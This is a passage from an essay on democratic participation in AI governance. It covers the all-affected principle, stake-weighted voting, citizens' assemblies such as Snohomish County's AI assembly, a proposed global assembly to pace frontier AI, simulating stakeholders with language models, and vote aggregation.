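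For this reason the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle has to cover everyone who would probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, restates the argument and accepts that it leads to a worldwide electorate that votes on everything. He thinks including too many people does no harm, because those with nothing at stake will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. That seems optimistic, since residents with nothing to lose from fraud-detection software may still vote for it because they dislike people who claim benefits. Goodin mentions the worry that these votes may not be random, and grants that a world electorate may be impossible in practice and perhaps undesirable as things are.

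*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that it makes the principle useless for drawing boundaries, its original purpose. Arrhenius would answer that an ideal can be useful even if nobody can apply it directly. A town that consults benefit claimants about the software comes closer to the ideal than one that consults only its accountants.

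The *all-subjected principle* is narrower and gives a say only to people whom a decision binds, either because it commands them or because someone will use force or penalties to make them comply. This explains why citizens should have a vote on their country's laws, but the principle also leaves out people with a serious grievance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy gives the example of a country whose pollution drifts across a border. Arrhenius mentions Danes living across the water from nuclear plants on Sweden's south coast, who could be killed by an accident even though Swedish rules on maintaining the plants do not bind them.

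*Who Should Decide?* (2024) points out that a law against stealing on American territory addresses everyone in the world, including people who will never go there. If being addressed by a law is enough to make someone subject to it, the all-subjected principle also produces a very large electorate.

### The rejected suitors

Robert Nozick, an American philosopher who defended a minimal state, published the best-known counterexample to the all-affected principle in 1974. In it, several men propose to a woman. Her choice affects all of them deeply, and those she turns down may be unhappy for years, but it would be absurd to give them a vote on whom she marries.

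The all-subjected principle seems to do better, since the woman doesn't order the men to marry anyone or pay her anything when she refuses them. But if one of them tries to force his way into her home, the police may remove him, and he is then subject to coercion. *Who Should Decide?* uses a similar case, of someone who insists on entering another person's flat. It would be just as absurd to require that he have a vote before he can legitimately be kept out. Both principles therefore depend on an account of people's rights that comes before any vote. In this case, the woman's right to choose her husband includes the right to refuse any suitor.

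So a person has a claim to a say only if the decision affects her and could damage a right or legitimate interest of hers. The Stanford entry suggests a similar approach, replacing the all-affected principle with institutions that let people protect their legitimate interests.

Having a lot at stake in a decision may not entitle someone to a vote. *Who Should Decide?* gives the example of applicants for a university post, who have more at stake than anyone else and a legitimate interest in fair treatment, but don't get to vote on the appointment. It concludes that affectedness is a better guide to whose interests decision-makers should consider than to who should decide, and that no single principle settles who should decide in every case. This is persuasive for hiring, but less reassuring where decision-makers have a strong reason to ignore someone's interests, because a say in the decision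 may then be the only protection that works.

Outsiders can also be protected without a vote. *Defining the demos* proposes letting groups govern themselves but prohibiting them from harming outsiders. Canada could negotiate with the United States over acid rain without any Canadian voting in an American election. Both methods need someone strong enough to enforce the limit or reach the agreement, and a family under suspicion from a benefits office has less power to do either than a national government.

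### Fraud software and face matching

In the benefits office, all claimants are subject to the software's results because the office has legal power over their payments. The all-subjected principle therefore includes even claimants the software never flags. The all-affected principle adds children who go without food when payments stop, caseworkers whose jobs change, and taxpayers.

A person who really is cheating the office is also deeply affected. Like a rejected suitor, he has no right to what he wants, which in his case is to keep receiving the money. But he does have a right to a fair hearing and a proportionate penalty. He has a claim to a say in how the office investigates people, but not in whether it should be able to catch him. The test applies to each interest a person has, so it can't sort people neatly into those who count and those who don't.

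Police face matching adds another difficulty, because people may not know that it affects them. Everyone whose photograph is in the police's collection runs some risk of a false match. A woman whom the police arrested ten years ago may since have moved to another state. The local police have no everyday authority over her and she can't vote in the town, but her picture is still in the collection. Passers-by whom a camera records are affected too, as are victims of crime, who have a legitimate interest in the police finding the right person. A town council that consulted only residents would miss some of these people, and a vendor would miss nearly all of them by consulting only police forces.

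### A frontier model

The most capable general-purpose models affect far more people, in more ways.

| Group | How the model can affect them | Does the developer's decision bind them? | Right or legitimate interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Wrong or harmful answers | Yes, through terms of use | Safety and honest information |
| Data workers | Low pay, distress from material they label | Yes, through their work contracts | Decent working conditions |
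| People described in training data | False or private statements about them | No | Privacy and reputation |
| Neighbours of data centres | Noise, pressure on water and electricity | No | Health and affordable supplies |
| People not yet born | Lasting damage from a catastrophe | Not yet | A world they can live in |
| Rival developers | Lost customers | No | None in keeping those customers |

The all-subjected principle covers users and data workers, who at least have a contract, but leaves out most of the others. It works poorly here because a developer can greatly harm people without ordering them to do anything. The all-affected principle includes everyone in the table, even the rivals, to whom the point about suitors applies. A translator who loses work to the model is a harder case. She isn't owed customers, but many people think a society owes something to workers whose trade disappears.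 Limiting the principle to legitimate interests doesn't settle such disputes, but it makes clear that they are about which interests are legitimate.

A person's claim also covers particular decisions, not the model as a whole. A neighbour of a data centre has a strong claim over where the building goes and how the company powers it, but no special claim over how the model answers questions about medicine. Whelan and Dahl both complained that the all-affected principle would require a different electorate for every decision. For a frontier model, it would be practical to group decisions, for example into those about the site, the labelling work and the release. A release that carries a risk of catastrophe is the only decision that affects nearly everyone.

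Existing electorates don't always include everyone affected by a decision. Arrhenius imagines American voters choosing between a nuclear test whose fallout would land in the United States and one near the border whose fallout would land in Mexico. They would choose the border, and that would be acceptable under a rule that required consulting only citizens. A town could likewise approve a data centre if the noise and the drain on the water supply fell on the next town.

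People who don't exist yet can't vote. Goodin considers having living people act as their guardians, as parents do for children, but doubts this would work for the distant future. If a generation lasts 30 years and everyone has two children, a person alive today will have hundreds of descendants in the generation born 300 years from now, each with hundreds of other ancestors equally responsible for them. (Goodin gives the number as 256, but ten doublings make 1,024, which strengthens his argument.) He concludes that the interests of future people should limit what a present majority may do. On this view, a vote by today's users for a release that risked permanent disaster would be undemocratic even if all of them took part.

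### Votes in proportion to stakes

Groups with a claim may not all deserve the same influence. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), propose that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". A person's stake is how much the decision affects her interests, which include far more than money. Feeling strongly about an issue does not by itself give someone a stake. The proposal also deals with the boundary problem, because someone with no stake gets no power.

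Suppose a town votes on whether to use the fraud software. The software would save the town money, making 10,000 residents better off by 1 unit of well-being each. It would also wrongly stop payments to 300 claimants, making them worse off by 50 units each.

| | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 10,000 | 300 | 97% in favour |
| Votes weighted by stake | 10,000 | 15,000 | 60% against |

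The software would do more harm than good, with gains of 10,000 units and losses of 15,000. Weighted voting reflects this because the votes on each side add up to the gains and losses. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that if everyone votes in her own interest, such a vote always picks the option with the larger total. Their version can also give more weight to gains for people who are badly off.

One argument for holding a vote even after someone has measured all the stakes is that a stake shows how much a decision matters to a person, but not which option is better for her. This reason doesn't apply in the invented town, where both are known, but it often would elsewhere. A blind user plainly has a lot at stake when a company redesigns its chatbot, but the designers may not know whether she would welcome the change.

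Measuring stakes is the main practical difficulty. If officials estimated the claimants' losses at 33 units each instead of 50, the weighted vote against would fall to 9,900 and the software would pass. Asking people to report their own stakes would invite exaggeration. If the 10,000 residents all claimed to gain 2 units instead of 1, they would win by 20,000 to 15,000. Officials could check the claims, but that would mean examining people's lives closely, and benefit claimants are already under that kind of scrutiny. Stakes also change with the options, so three versions of the software would need three sets of weights, one for each pair.

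Nobody knows in advance which 300 people the software will wrongly accuse. If all 10,300 residents were equally at risk, each would have about a 3% chance of losing 50 units, and the average resident would have a net loss of about half a unit. Residents who understood this and voted in their own interest would reject the software even with one vote each. Weighting votes therefore matters most when the danger falls on a group identifiable beforehand, such as people who claim benefits.

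Many people would object to unequal votes even if stakes could be measured perfectly. Giving each citizen one vote treats them all as equals. Under the weighted scheme, an official would have to tell a resident that her vote counted for a fiftieth of her neighbour's. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that equal votes show respect when stakes are roughly equal, as in a national election, but that when stakes are very unequal, it is disrespectful to let people with little to lose outvote those with a great deal to lose. They firmly reject John Stuart Mill's plan to give educated people extra votes, because knowing more doesn't give anyone a right to decide for others.

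Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, also defend weighting, but they object that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weights depend on a theory of social justice, when citizens disagree about justice and ought to settle the matter together. This is a strong objection, since whoever chose the theory would be choosing the weights. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula compares how each person would fare under the two options, so Angell and Huseby seem mistaken when they say it would give two equally well-off people the same stake even if a decision affected one far more than the other. Their own version measures a person's stake by how much a decision affects her control over her life. They admit that some rich people, having many interests, would end up with more influence than some poor people.

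A rival scheme from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among the issues that affect them. This would discourage people from exaggerating their stake in an issue, because a vote used on fraud software could not also be used on housing. But a family affected by several AI systems at once would have to spread its votes thinly, while a family affected by fewer could concentrate them.

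Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer proportionality as a guideline and don't insist on exact weights. Rough versions already exist. Towns decide local matters, and Fung and Gray mention parent–teacher associations, which give the families at a school more influence than the rest of the neighbourhood. German works councils are a looser example, since they give a company's employees, but not its customers, a say over monitoring technology. An AI developer could follow the guideline without calculating weights by giving the people with the most to lose more say in the decision.

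### Who draws up the list

In *value-sensitive design*, which Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, a design team lists both *direct stakeholders*, who use a system, and *indirect stakeholders*, who don't use it but are affected by it. For electronic medical records, doctors and nurses are direct stakeholders and patients are usually indirect ones. In one study, Friedman's team put a camera above a university plaza and showed the live picture on a screen in an office, as a substitute for a window. The office worker was the user, but the researchers also surveyed 750 people who walked through the plaza, whom an ordinary test of the screen would have left out.

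Value-sensitive design is one of several starting points, and each tends to miss different people.

| Method | People it tends to find | People it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Using customer and staff lists | Users and employees | Anyone who never signed up |
| Ranking people by influence and interest | Those who could help or block the project | Those with little influence |
| Listing direct and indirect stakeholders | Patients, relatives, passers-by | People in roles the team didn't imagine |
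| Working back from possible harms | People exposed to known hazards | People exposed to unexpected ones |
| Asking each participant whom else to invite | Members of connected groups | Isolated people |
| Issuing an open call | People with time and strong views | People unaware that the system affects them |

Ranking people by influence is common in business, where a manager may mainly want to know who could stop a project, but it is a poor choice for safety because it gives the least attention to people who can't defend themselves. Working back from harms fits safety best, and a team could also list indirect stakeholders to find people that either method alone would miss. For face matching, starting from a wrongful arrest would lead the team to people in the photo collection, and listing indirect stakeholders might remind it of their families and employers.

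With all of these methods, the organiser usually chooses who takes part. Project leaders did so in nearly all the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, and a leader with a deadline has a reason to prefer agreeable people. Even an open call reaches only the places where someone advertises it. An organiser could reduce this problem by publishing the list of participants with reasons and letting anyone left out appeal to an independent body. The body could do this without a perfect theory of who counts as affected. Fung and Gray suggest a modest use of the all-affected principle as a tripwire, which prompts an investigation whenever a decision damages the important interests of someone who has no influence over it. Foster parents who discovered that the fraud software kept misclassifying their allowances as undeclared income could then claim a place, even though the organiser had overlooked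 them.

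## How affected groups are represented

A benefits office may have thousands of claimants but room for only twenty people at a meeting about its fraud software, so a few people have to speak for the rest. Hanna Pitkin, an American political theorist, argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that speaking for others can mean several things. A representative may resemble the group in background or circumstances. She may act for the group by pursuing its interests and responding to its wishes. Or she may represent it formally, because its members authorised her to act and she has to answer to them for what she did.

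One person rarely resembles a group, acts for it and has its authority. A mother whom the software once wrongly accused resembles the families at risk, but nobody chose her, and other families may disagree with her. A lawyer who defends such families acts for them but may never have claimed a benefit. A delegate elected by the claimants has their authority but might do little for them between elections. This is why Pitkin thought the formal view incomplete. Authorisation concerns how representation begins and accountability how it ends, and neither covers what a representative should do in between. She also doubted that resemblance was enough, because people can hold representatives to account for their actions but hardly for their characteristics.

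The table applies these distinctions to four common ways of choosing who takes part.

| Method | Resembles the group? | Acts for it? | Authorised by it and answerable to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open invitation | Rarely | Volunteers mostly speak for themselves | No |
| Seats for organised groups | Depends on whom the organisation sends | Usually | Yes, if the organisation answers to its members |
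| Random selection | Yes for large groups, often not for small ones | Only if members choose to | No |
| Intermediaries such as ombudsmen | Rarely | Yes, within a mandate | Usually answerable to someone else |

### Volunteers and organised groups

Mackey Guenther used to collect residents' comments on planning for the city of Edmonds, in Washington State. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), he found that open invitations mostly attract people already involved in politics. Older, retired homeowners turn up in much larger numbers than younger working families. An open meeting is still a good way to discover a problem the organisers hadn't thought of, since one affected person, such as a foster parent with a misclassified allowance, can bring it to their attention. But it is a poor way to find out how many people have the problem or what solution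 they would accept.

Governments often give seats to organised groups. For example, the Washington State Attorney General's Office lists each member of the state's AI task force, which published its final report in July 2026, with the "stakeholder group" they come from. An organisation such as a trade union can follow a technical subject for years, pay someone to read the documents and replace a delegate who does badly. But this works only for people who have an organisation. Families wrongly accused of fraud usually have no connection with one another before the accusation, and few form an association afterwards. Whoever assigns the seats also decides which of several rival organisations speaks for a group.

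### How a citizens' assembly works

A *citizens' assembly* is a group of residents chosen by lot who study a question, deliberate and make recommendations. DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes the method, traces it to ancient Athens in its *Assembling an Assembly Guide*. The guide cites an OECD database of 733 assemblies and similar processes held between 1986 and October 2023, on subjects from abortion to city planning.

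The lottery usually has two rounds. Organisers post invitations to thousands of random addresses, and people willing to serve reply with details such as their age, gender and neighbourhood. A computer then draws the members from these volunteers, using quotas so that the group matches the population on each characteristic. Suppose half the adults in a town are over 50, but the volunteers for a 40-member assembly include 300 people over 50 and only 100 younger people. The assembly needs 20 of each, so an older volunteer has a 1 in 15 chance of a seat and a younger one has a 1 in 5 chance. With several quotas at once, the chances can become very uneven. In 2021 Bailey Flanigan and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a program then in use gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection, and they published a method that makes the chances as equal as the quotas allow.

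Quotas can correct only for traits the organisers measure. If people who distrust the government throw away their invitation letters, the assembly will have too few of them, even if it matches the census on age, gender and race.

Members then hear from experts and question them, discuss the evidence in small groups with facilitators, draft proposals and vote. Their report goes to the authority that commissioned it, which can usually reject it. The members resemble the population, but the population didn't authorise them and can't remove them. Supporters see this as an advantage, because members who don't have to win an election can change their minds in public. DemocracyNext also cites a 2021 survey of France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, in which between 55% and 71% of respondents thought governments should have to carry out assemblies' recommendations. This is evidence that many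 people like the idea, but liking the idea doesn't amount to consenting to a particular assembly's decisions.

### Snohomish County

In 2025, reporters at KNKX and Cascade PBS used public records to show that local officials in Washington state were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. Council members in Snohomish County, which is north of Seattle and has about 870,000 people, wanted to know what rules residents thought the county should have. The council passed a resolution supporting a civic assembly on AI and agreed to formally receive its recommendations, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. Civic Genius, part of the League, ran the assembly over three weekends in May and June 2026 with money from five foundations. The director of Civic Genius knew of no earlier civic assembly on AI.

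Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. Organisers selected 40 residents, of whom 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final stage, according to *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article written in partnership with a company whose chief executive spoke at the assembly. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, a page for an event in November, still gives the number who deliberated as 40. The organisers provided childcare and paid members $500 for about 40 hours, which is below the state's minimum wage.

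On the first weekend, members heard from specialists in technology, law and government. On the second, they acted out scenes, including one in which a person having a heart attack calls an emergency line and gets an obtuse automated operator. On the third, they voted anonymously on their phones and approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, each of which needed 80% to pass. Just one was unanimous, that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to the problem. Others would require people to make all final decisions, officials to disclose when AI has helped to answer an email, and an employee to check any algorithmic result that harms a resident. The assembly also asked for a permanent oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees.

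Members disagreed about a safety standard, much as Amazon and the ACLU did. One group proposed that the county stop using any system if an audit found its error rate was above 15%. Some other members thought the limit should be closer to 5%.

The 80% rule mattered most for a proposal that the county use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department or type of job. It got 79%. If all 29 members voted, 23 were in favour, and one more vote would have passed it. A high threshold makes it harder for the council to dismiss what passes, but it also lets six people block something most of the assembly wants. County employees had the most to lose in this case, and none of them was among the speakers. A county spokeswoman said the executive had kept staff out to protect the assembly's independence. Several members said they would have liked to hear from the people they were writing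 policy for.

The organisers also controlled the agenda. The county already used Microsoft Copilot, licence-plate cameras and a program that suggests questions to emergency operators, and one member asked why the assembly was meeting if the county had already made those decisions. Jessica Rhodes, who works in a primary school, complained that facilitators steered members away from the environmental effects of data centres. Civic Genius replied that it had to concentrate on what the county controls, which is reasonable if the aim is advice the council can act on. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own environmental proposals, which the facilitators eventually put in an appendix.

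Jared Mead, a council member who had co-sponsored the resolution, said the council probably couldn't adopt every proposal but that he would be disappointed if it just filed them away (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*). The council recognised the assembly's work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*), but by early December there was no report of a vote to put the recommendations into law. FIDE North America is due to provide an evaluation, but its role also includes advising on the assembly's design (National Civic League, *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*), so it will be assessing a process it helped to shape.

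### When only 1% of residents are heavily affected

A random sample is good at resembling a whole county and bad at including a small part of it. Suppose software that checks benefit claims heavily affects 1% of residents, which in Snohomish would be about 8,700 people. The chance that a random member is not one of them is 0.99, so the chance that an assembly of 40 includes at least one is

1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup> ≈ 0.33

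The assembly would have a two-in-three chance of including nobody who had lived with the software. It would need 299 members to have a 95% chance of including at least one such person.

| Members | At least one from a group of 1% | At least one from a group of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 25% | 77% |
| 40 | 33% | 87% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 299 | 95% | Almost certain |

Even the assembly of 299 would have only about three members from the group on average, and the rest could outvote them. The actual number may be lower, because people struggling with a benefits office have less time to answer invitation letters.

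Organisers can fix this by reserving seats. If they kept 4 of the 40 seats for people heavily affected by the software, those people would be represented at ten times their share of the population. That is unfair if everyone has the same amount at stake, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle that influence should be proportional to stakes would support it.

The usual objection to a reserved seat is that it implies a group's members all agree. A claimant in such a seat may find that everyone asks her for "the claimants' view", although claimants disagree about fraud as much as anyone does. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge took this danger seriously in a 1999 article on whether black people should represent black people and women should represent women. She concluded that the benefits of having members represent their own group still outweigh the drawbacks in some circumstances, for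 instance when the group has good reason to distrust the majority, or when its interests on an issue are so new that no party has worked out a position on them. Both conditions often hold for people affected by AI. Mansbridge also thought that a group needs several representatives to reflect the differences among its members.

Suppose 70% of the affected families want the office to scrap the software and 30% would keep it with a better appeals process. With only one seat, only one side can be represented. If the office fills four seats by lot from a long list of these families, the chance that both sides are represented is 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup> − 0.3<sup>4</sup>, or about 75%. The objection is therefore a better reason to reserve several seats and fill them by lot than to reserve none.

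A harder problem is that people have to identify themselves to take a reserved seat. Someone under investigation for fraud, or without legal papers, may prefer not to tell the authority running the assembly.

### Ombudsmen and civil society groups

Ombudsmen and civil society organisations already deal with affected families' complaints every week. An ombudsman is an official who investigates complaints against a public body. In Dutch cities, the council appoints the ombudsman, and the administration has to cooperate with the ombudsman's investigations. Civil society organisations cannot compel cooperation, but they can publish research and put pressure on people who can.

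*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, August 2026) tested what these intermediaries could add to a safety analysis. The researchers worked with a Dutch city whose public algorithm register listed 18 systems in use and two retired ones. They picked Avola, a program that turns welfare legislation into a set of rules. Legal experts check the rules. Caseworkers consult Avola when deciding whether someone qualifies for benefits, but they make the final decision.

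Eight people from the city's staff, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups took part. After learning about the register and the program in earlier stages, they mapped the system around Avola, including who could correct whom and what information each person received. The researchers then used the maps in a hazard analysis of the kind that Leveson and her colleagues developed, which looks for places where control could fail. They identified hazards that nobody could have seen from the register alone: the office could deny benefits to people entitled to them, the system could get worse over time, and people could be unable to contest a wrong decision.

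This is good evidence that a safety analysis needs more than a public register. It is weaker evidence about intermediaries, because city staff also contributed and eight people studying one program can't show whose knowledge was decisive. No welfare claimants took part, which De Troya and colleagues defend by arguing that people can recognise an injustice without expert help but often need legal or technical expertise to prove it. Himmelreich, who wants to strengthen existing institutions before adding new ones, would probably approve.

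In Pitkin's terms, the ombudsman acts for claimants but answers to the city council. If she settles for a small change to a letter when the families wanted the program stopped, they can't dismiss her. She also hears only from people who complain, so a family that believes the computer must be right will never contact her. Interviewing a few families whose claims the office rejected but who never complained would fill part of that gap.

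### Assemblies and the United Nations

Choosing representatives gets harder when the affected group is most of humanity. In 2025 the United Nations set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to give ordinary people a regular place in it. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research body) and groups from India, Uganda and elsewhere. In the campaign's design, communities hold their own assemblies on AI, and a global deliberation feeds into the UN's meetings.

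So far the campaign has produced plans more than decisions. It launched a white paper around the time of the Geneva meeting. At the end of July it published recommendations for the next Dialogue, so it was still asking the UN for a place after the first meeting had ended. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. These assemblies would depend on which organisations offered to run them, and the campaign's website invites anyone interested to sign up. Even if each assembly chose its members by lot, the communities would have volunteered, and places without an active charity or university would tend to be missing.

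### A global assembly to pace frontier AI

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, propose a global citizens' assembly on how fast companies should develop the most capable models. In 2023, they and Andrew Sorota argued for random selection in *Fortune*.

They were responding to statements the heads of three AI companies had made eleven days earlier. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower improvement in AI models and promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access to the company's systems, similar to an employee's. Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and made the same promise. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also called on the US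 government to support an international slowdown.

Landemore and Tang argue that the companies can't slow down just by agreeing that they should. Each company fears that its rivals will carry on, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other. The two races are connected, because the main argument American companies and officials make against binding rules is that China would win.

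The essay compares both races to a stag hunt, a problem that game theorists take from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare stands for the lead that one company or country can gain by racing. The table gives invented values for a company's choice.

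| The company's choice | All its rivals slow down | At least one rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 6 | 6 |

If the company thinks there is a probability *p* that all its rivals will slow down, slowing down is worth 10*p* to it on average, and racing is worth 6, so it should slow down only if *p* is above 60%. If it thinks each of six rivals is 90% likely to slow down, independently of the others, *p* is 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 53%, and it races. If that 90% rises to 95%, *p* is about 74% and it slows down. In a stag hunt, a modest increase in trust can therefore be enough to get companies to slow down without punishing those that race.

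Landemore and Tang call this increase in trust "assurance", and they think it needs both verification and a witness whom every side believes. Outside evaluators could do some of the verifying, but a rival company or government has little reason to trust evaluators whom a developer brings in and who judge the developer by thresholds it wrote. Landemore and Tang expect all sides to trust the assembly because it would be independent of frontier companies and national governments and would represent the diversity of humanity.

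The most important assumption is that the race is a stag hunt. Suppose a company thinks that racing while everyone else slows down would give it a permanent advantage worth 12. Racing is then better whatever its rivals do, since 12 is more than 10 and 6 is more than 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance doesn't solve it, because a company that is certain its rivals have slowed down still does better by racing. The three executives' statements don't show which game they are playing, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma also wants its rivals to slow down and has good reason to say so in public. Promising evaluators access is better evidence, because the company gives something up by doing it.

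If the situation is a stag hunt, the assembly could work without enforcement power, but it would still need accurate and timely information. Its members couldn't inspect a training run, so they would rely on evaluators, who would need the companies' permission, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. If the assembly learned of a breach three months late, the companies that had kept their promises would already have lost that time. The executives' promises also don't cover secret government projects.

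Trust could also fail for political reasons. If an assembly of 100 reflected the world's population, about 17 members would come from China and 4 from the United States. American officials might object to those numbers and doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely. The Chinese government might distrust whoever organised and paid for the assembly. Rivals have checked on each other without a neutral witness before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites, so each side could rely on its own people. AI companies would be reluctant to let a competitor's inspectors see how they train their models. That is the best argument for a neutral witness, but a technical agency could also fill that role.

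An assembly seems better suited to deciding what the companies and governments should promise than to checking whether they kept the promise. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. A global assembly could also decide how much evidence of safety a company needs before it trains a more capable model, and leave inspectors to apply the rule. But Landemore wrote in August, in Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, that a worldwide process ending in a global assembly would be the right approach given a few years, but "we may not have that much time".

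### Asking a language model to stand in

Simulating the people who are missing would be much faster. Suppose the benefits office can't persuade any wrongly accused families to come to its meetings, so it prompts a language model to answer as 100 of them would.

Language models can simulate people fairly accurately when those people have already said a great deal about themselves. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered a standard social survey as each person. The model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as they matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeated 80% of her answers, a model that matched 68% of her original answers would score 85%. Simulations based only on demographic details were less accurate, and an office usually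 has nothing more than those details for people who never took part.

Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They found that when a model answered as a member of a group, its answers were often closer to what outsiders imagined the group would say than to what its members said. The answers also varied too little. The way developers train models may explain both faults. Much of the text about a group comes from people outside it, and a model trained to predict likely words will favour the typical answer. If 70% of the accused families want the software scrapped, a model that always gives the most likely answer will give that answer 100% of the time.

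Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, and newer ones may do better. The office would still have trouble finding out how well a model simulates its claimants, because measuring the error requires answers from real families. If the office can get enough of those answers, it has much less need for the simulation. It could reasonably use the model to prepare for consulting real claimants, for instance by finding confusing survey questions or listing objections that staff should ask about.

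Even a perfectly accurate simulation would only resemble the families, who didn't authorise it and can't question or replace it. The office, meanwhile, can reword the prompt until it gets answers it likes. An accurate prediction that the families would agree to something is also different from their agreement. A hospital can't operate on a conscious patient just because a computer predicts that she would sign the consent form. Simulation seems easier to justify for people who could never attend, such as those not yet born, because it doesn't take a seat they could have filled. But nobody will be able to compare the model's answers with those people's own answers until long after the decision.

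## How many people's judgements become one rule

People who take part in a decision about an AI system usually disagree, so someone has to turn their views into an instruction the system can follow. *Aggregation* is any procedure that turns many people's judgements into one result, such as counting votes, taking an average or keeping only the proposals that nearly everyone accepts. Different procedures can produce different results from the same judgements.

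Suppose a claimant, a caseworker and a taxpayer advise the benefits office on its fraud software. The office could set a strict threshold that flags few families, set a loose one that flags many, or not use the software.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | No software | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
| Caseworker | Strict threshold | Loose threshold | No software |
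| Taxpayer | Loose threshold | No software | Strict threshold |

The taxpayer thinks software with a strict threshold would cost as much as software with a loose one but catch too few cheats to pay for itself. Each ranking makes sense, but together they form a cycle. The claimant and the taxpayer prefer no software to a strict threshold, the claimant and the caseworker prefer a strict threshold to a loose one, and the caseworker and the taxpayer prefer a loose threshold to no software. Whichever option the office chooses, two of its three advisers would prefer the same alternative.

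Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem, described such cycles in 1785. They give power to whoever decides the order of the votes. If the office holds the first vote between no software and the strict threshold, and the second between the winner and the loose threshold, the loose threshold wins. Either of the other options would win if it entered last.

### What Arrow's theorem leaves open

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that take each person's ranking of three or more options and produce a ranking for the group, and he set four conditions:

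1. The rule produces a consistent ranking, without cycles, whatever rankings people submit.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
3. The group's order of any two options depends only on how people order those two.
4. No single person's preferences always prevail.

No rule meets all four conditions when there are more than two options. With only two, an ordinary majority vote meets them all, so the theorem doesn't show that groups cannot make sensible decisions.

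Choosing a number is often easy too. In a dispute like the Snohomish County assembly's over a maximum error rate, if each member has an ideal limit and likes other limits less the further they are from it, no cycle can arise, and the middle ideal, or median, beats any other limit in a majority vote. Bachmann and colleagues suggest median-based procedures for thresholds because these reduce the effect of extreme or tactical answers. If five members want limits of 2%, 4%, 5%, 10% and 15%, the median is 5% and the average is 7.2%. If the last member pretends to want 50%, the average rises to 14.2%, close to the 15% she really wants, but the median stays at 5%.

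Rankings also leave out how much an option matters to someone. Weighting votes by stakes adds that information, so the theorem no longer applies, but someone then has to compare one person's loss with another's. The remaining way to avoid the theorem's result is to give up one of its conditions, usually the third.

### Models that voted on food deliveries

An early experiment in Pittsburgh used that approach. The non-profit 412 Food Rescue sends volunteers to carry surplus food from shops and canteens to charities. On a busy day, each of its dispatchers had to find recipients for more than 100 donations. They tended to think of charities they had used recently, so 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations. The organisation wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, but its staff were unsure how to weigh a short drive for volunteers against delivering to a poor neighbourhood.

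In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let the people involved settle this. Over a year, employees, charity workers, volunteers and donors built 23 models of their own judgement. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients, and a program learned how much weight they gave to factors such as distance, poverty and the time since the last donation. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who finished every session, ten preferred the learned model and five preferred their own rules.

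For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible charities, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With *m* options, the option in position *k* on a list gets *m* − *k* points, and the option with the most points wins. In an example in *WeBuildAI*, one voter ranks three options *a*, *b*, *c* and another ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*. Option *a* gets 2 points, *b* gets 3 and *c* gets 1, so *b* wins. If the second voter moved *c* to the bottom of her list, *a* and *b* would tie on 3 points, even though neither voter had changed her mind about which of the two was better. This breaks Arrow's third condition, and it gives the second voter a reason to exaggerate her dislike of *a*.

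All but one of the participants thought that votes should depend on people's roles. On average they gave 46% of the voting power to the organisation's staff, 24% to charities, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Because only three employees took part, each employee's model had about 15% of the votes, while each charity worker's had 3%. The charities' clients, who eat the food, had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients rarely know where the food comes from and that the organisation had no contact details for them, so charity workers spoke on their behalf.

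The researchers then replayed 1,760 past donations to see where the combined models would have sent them.

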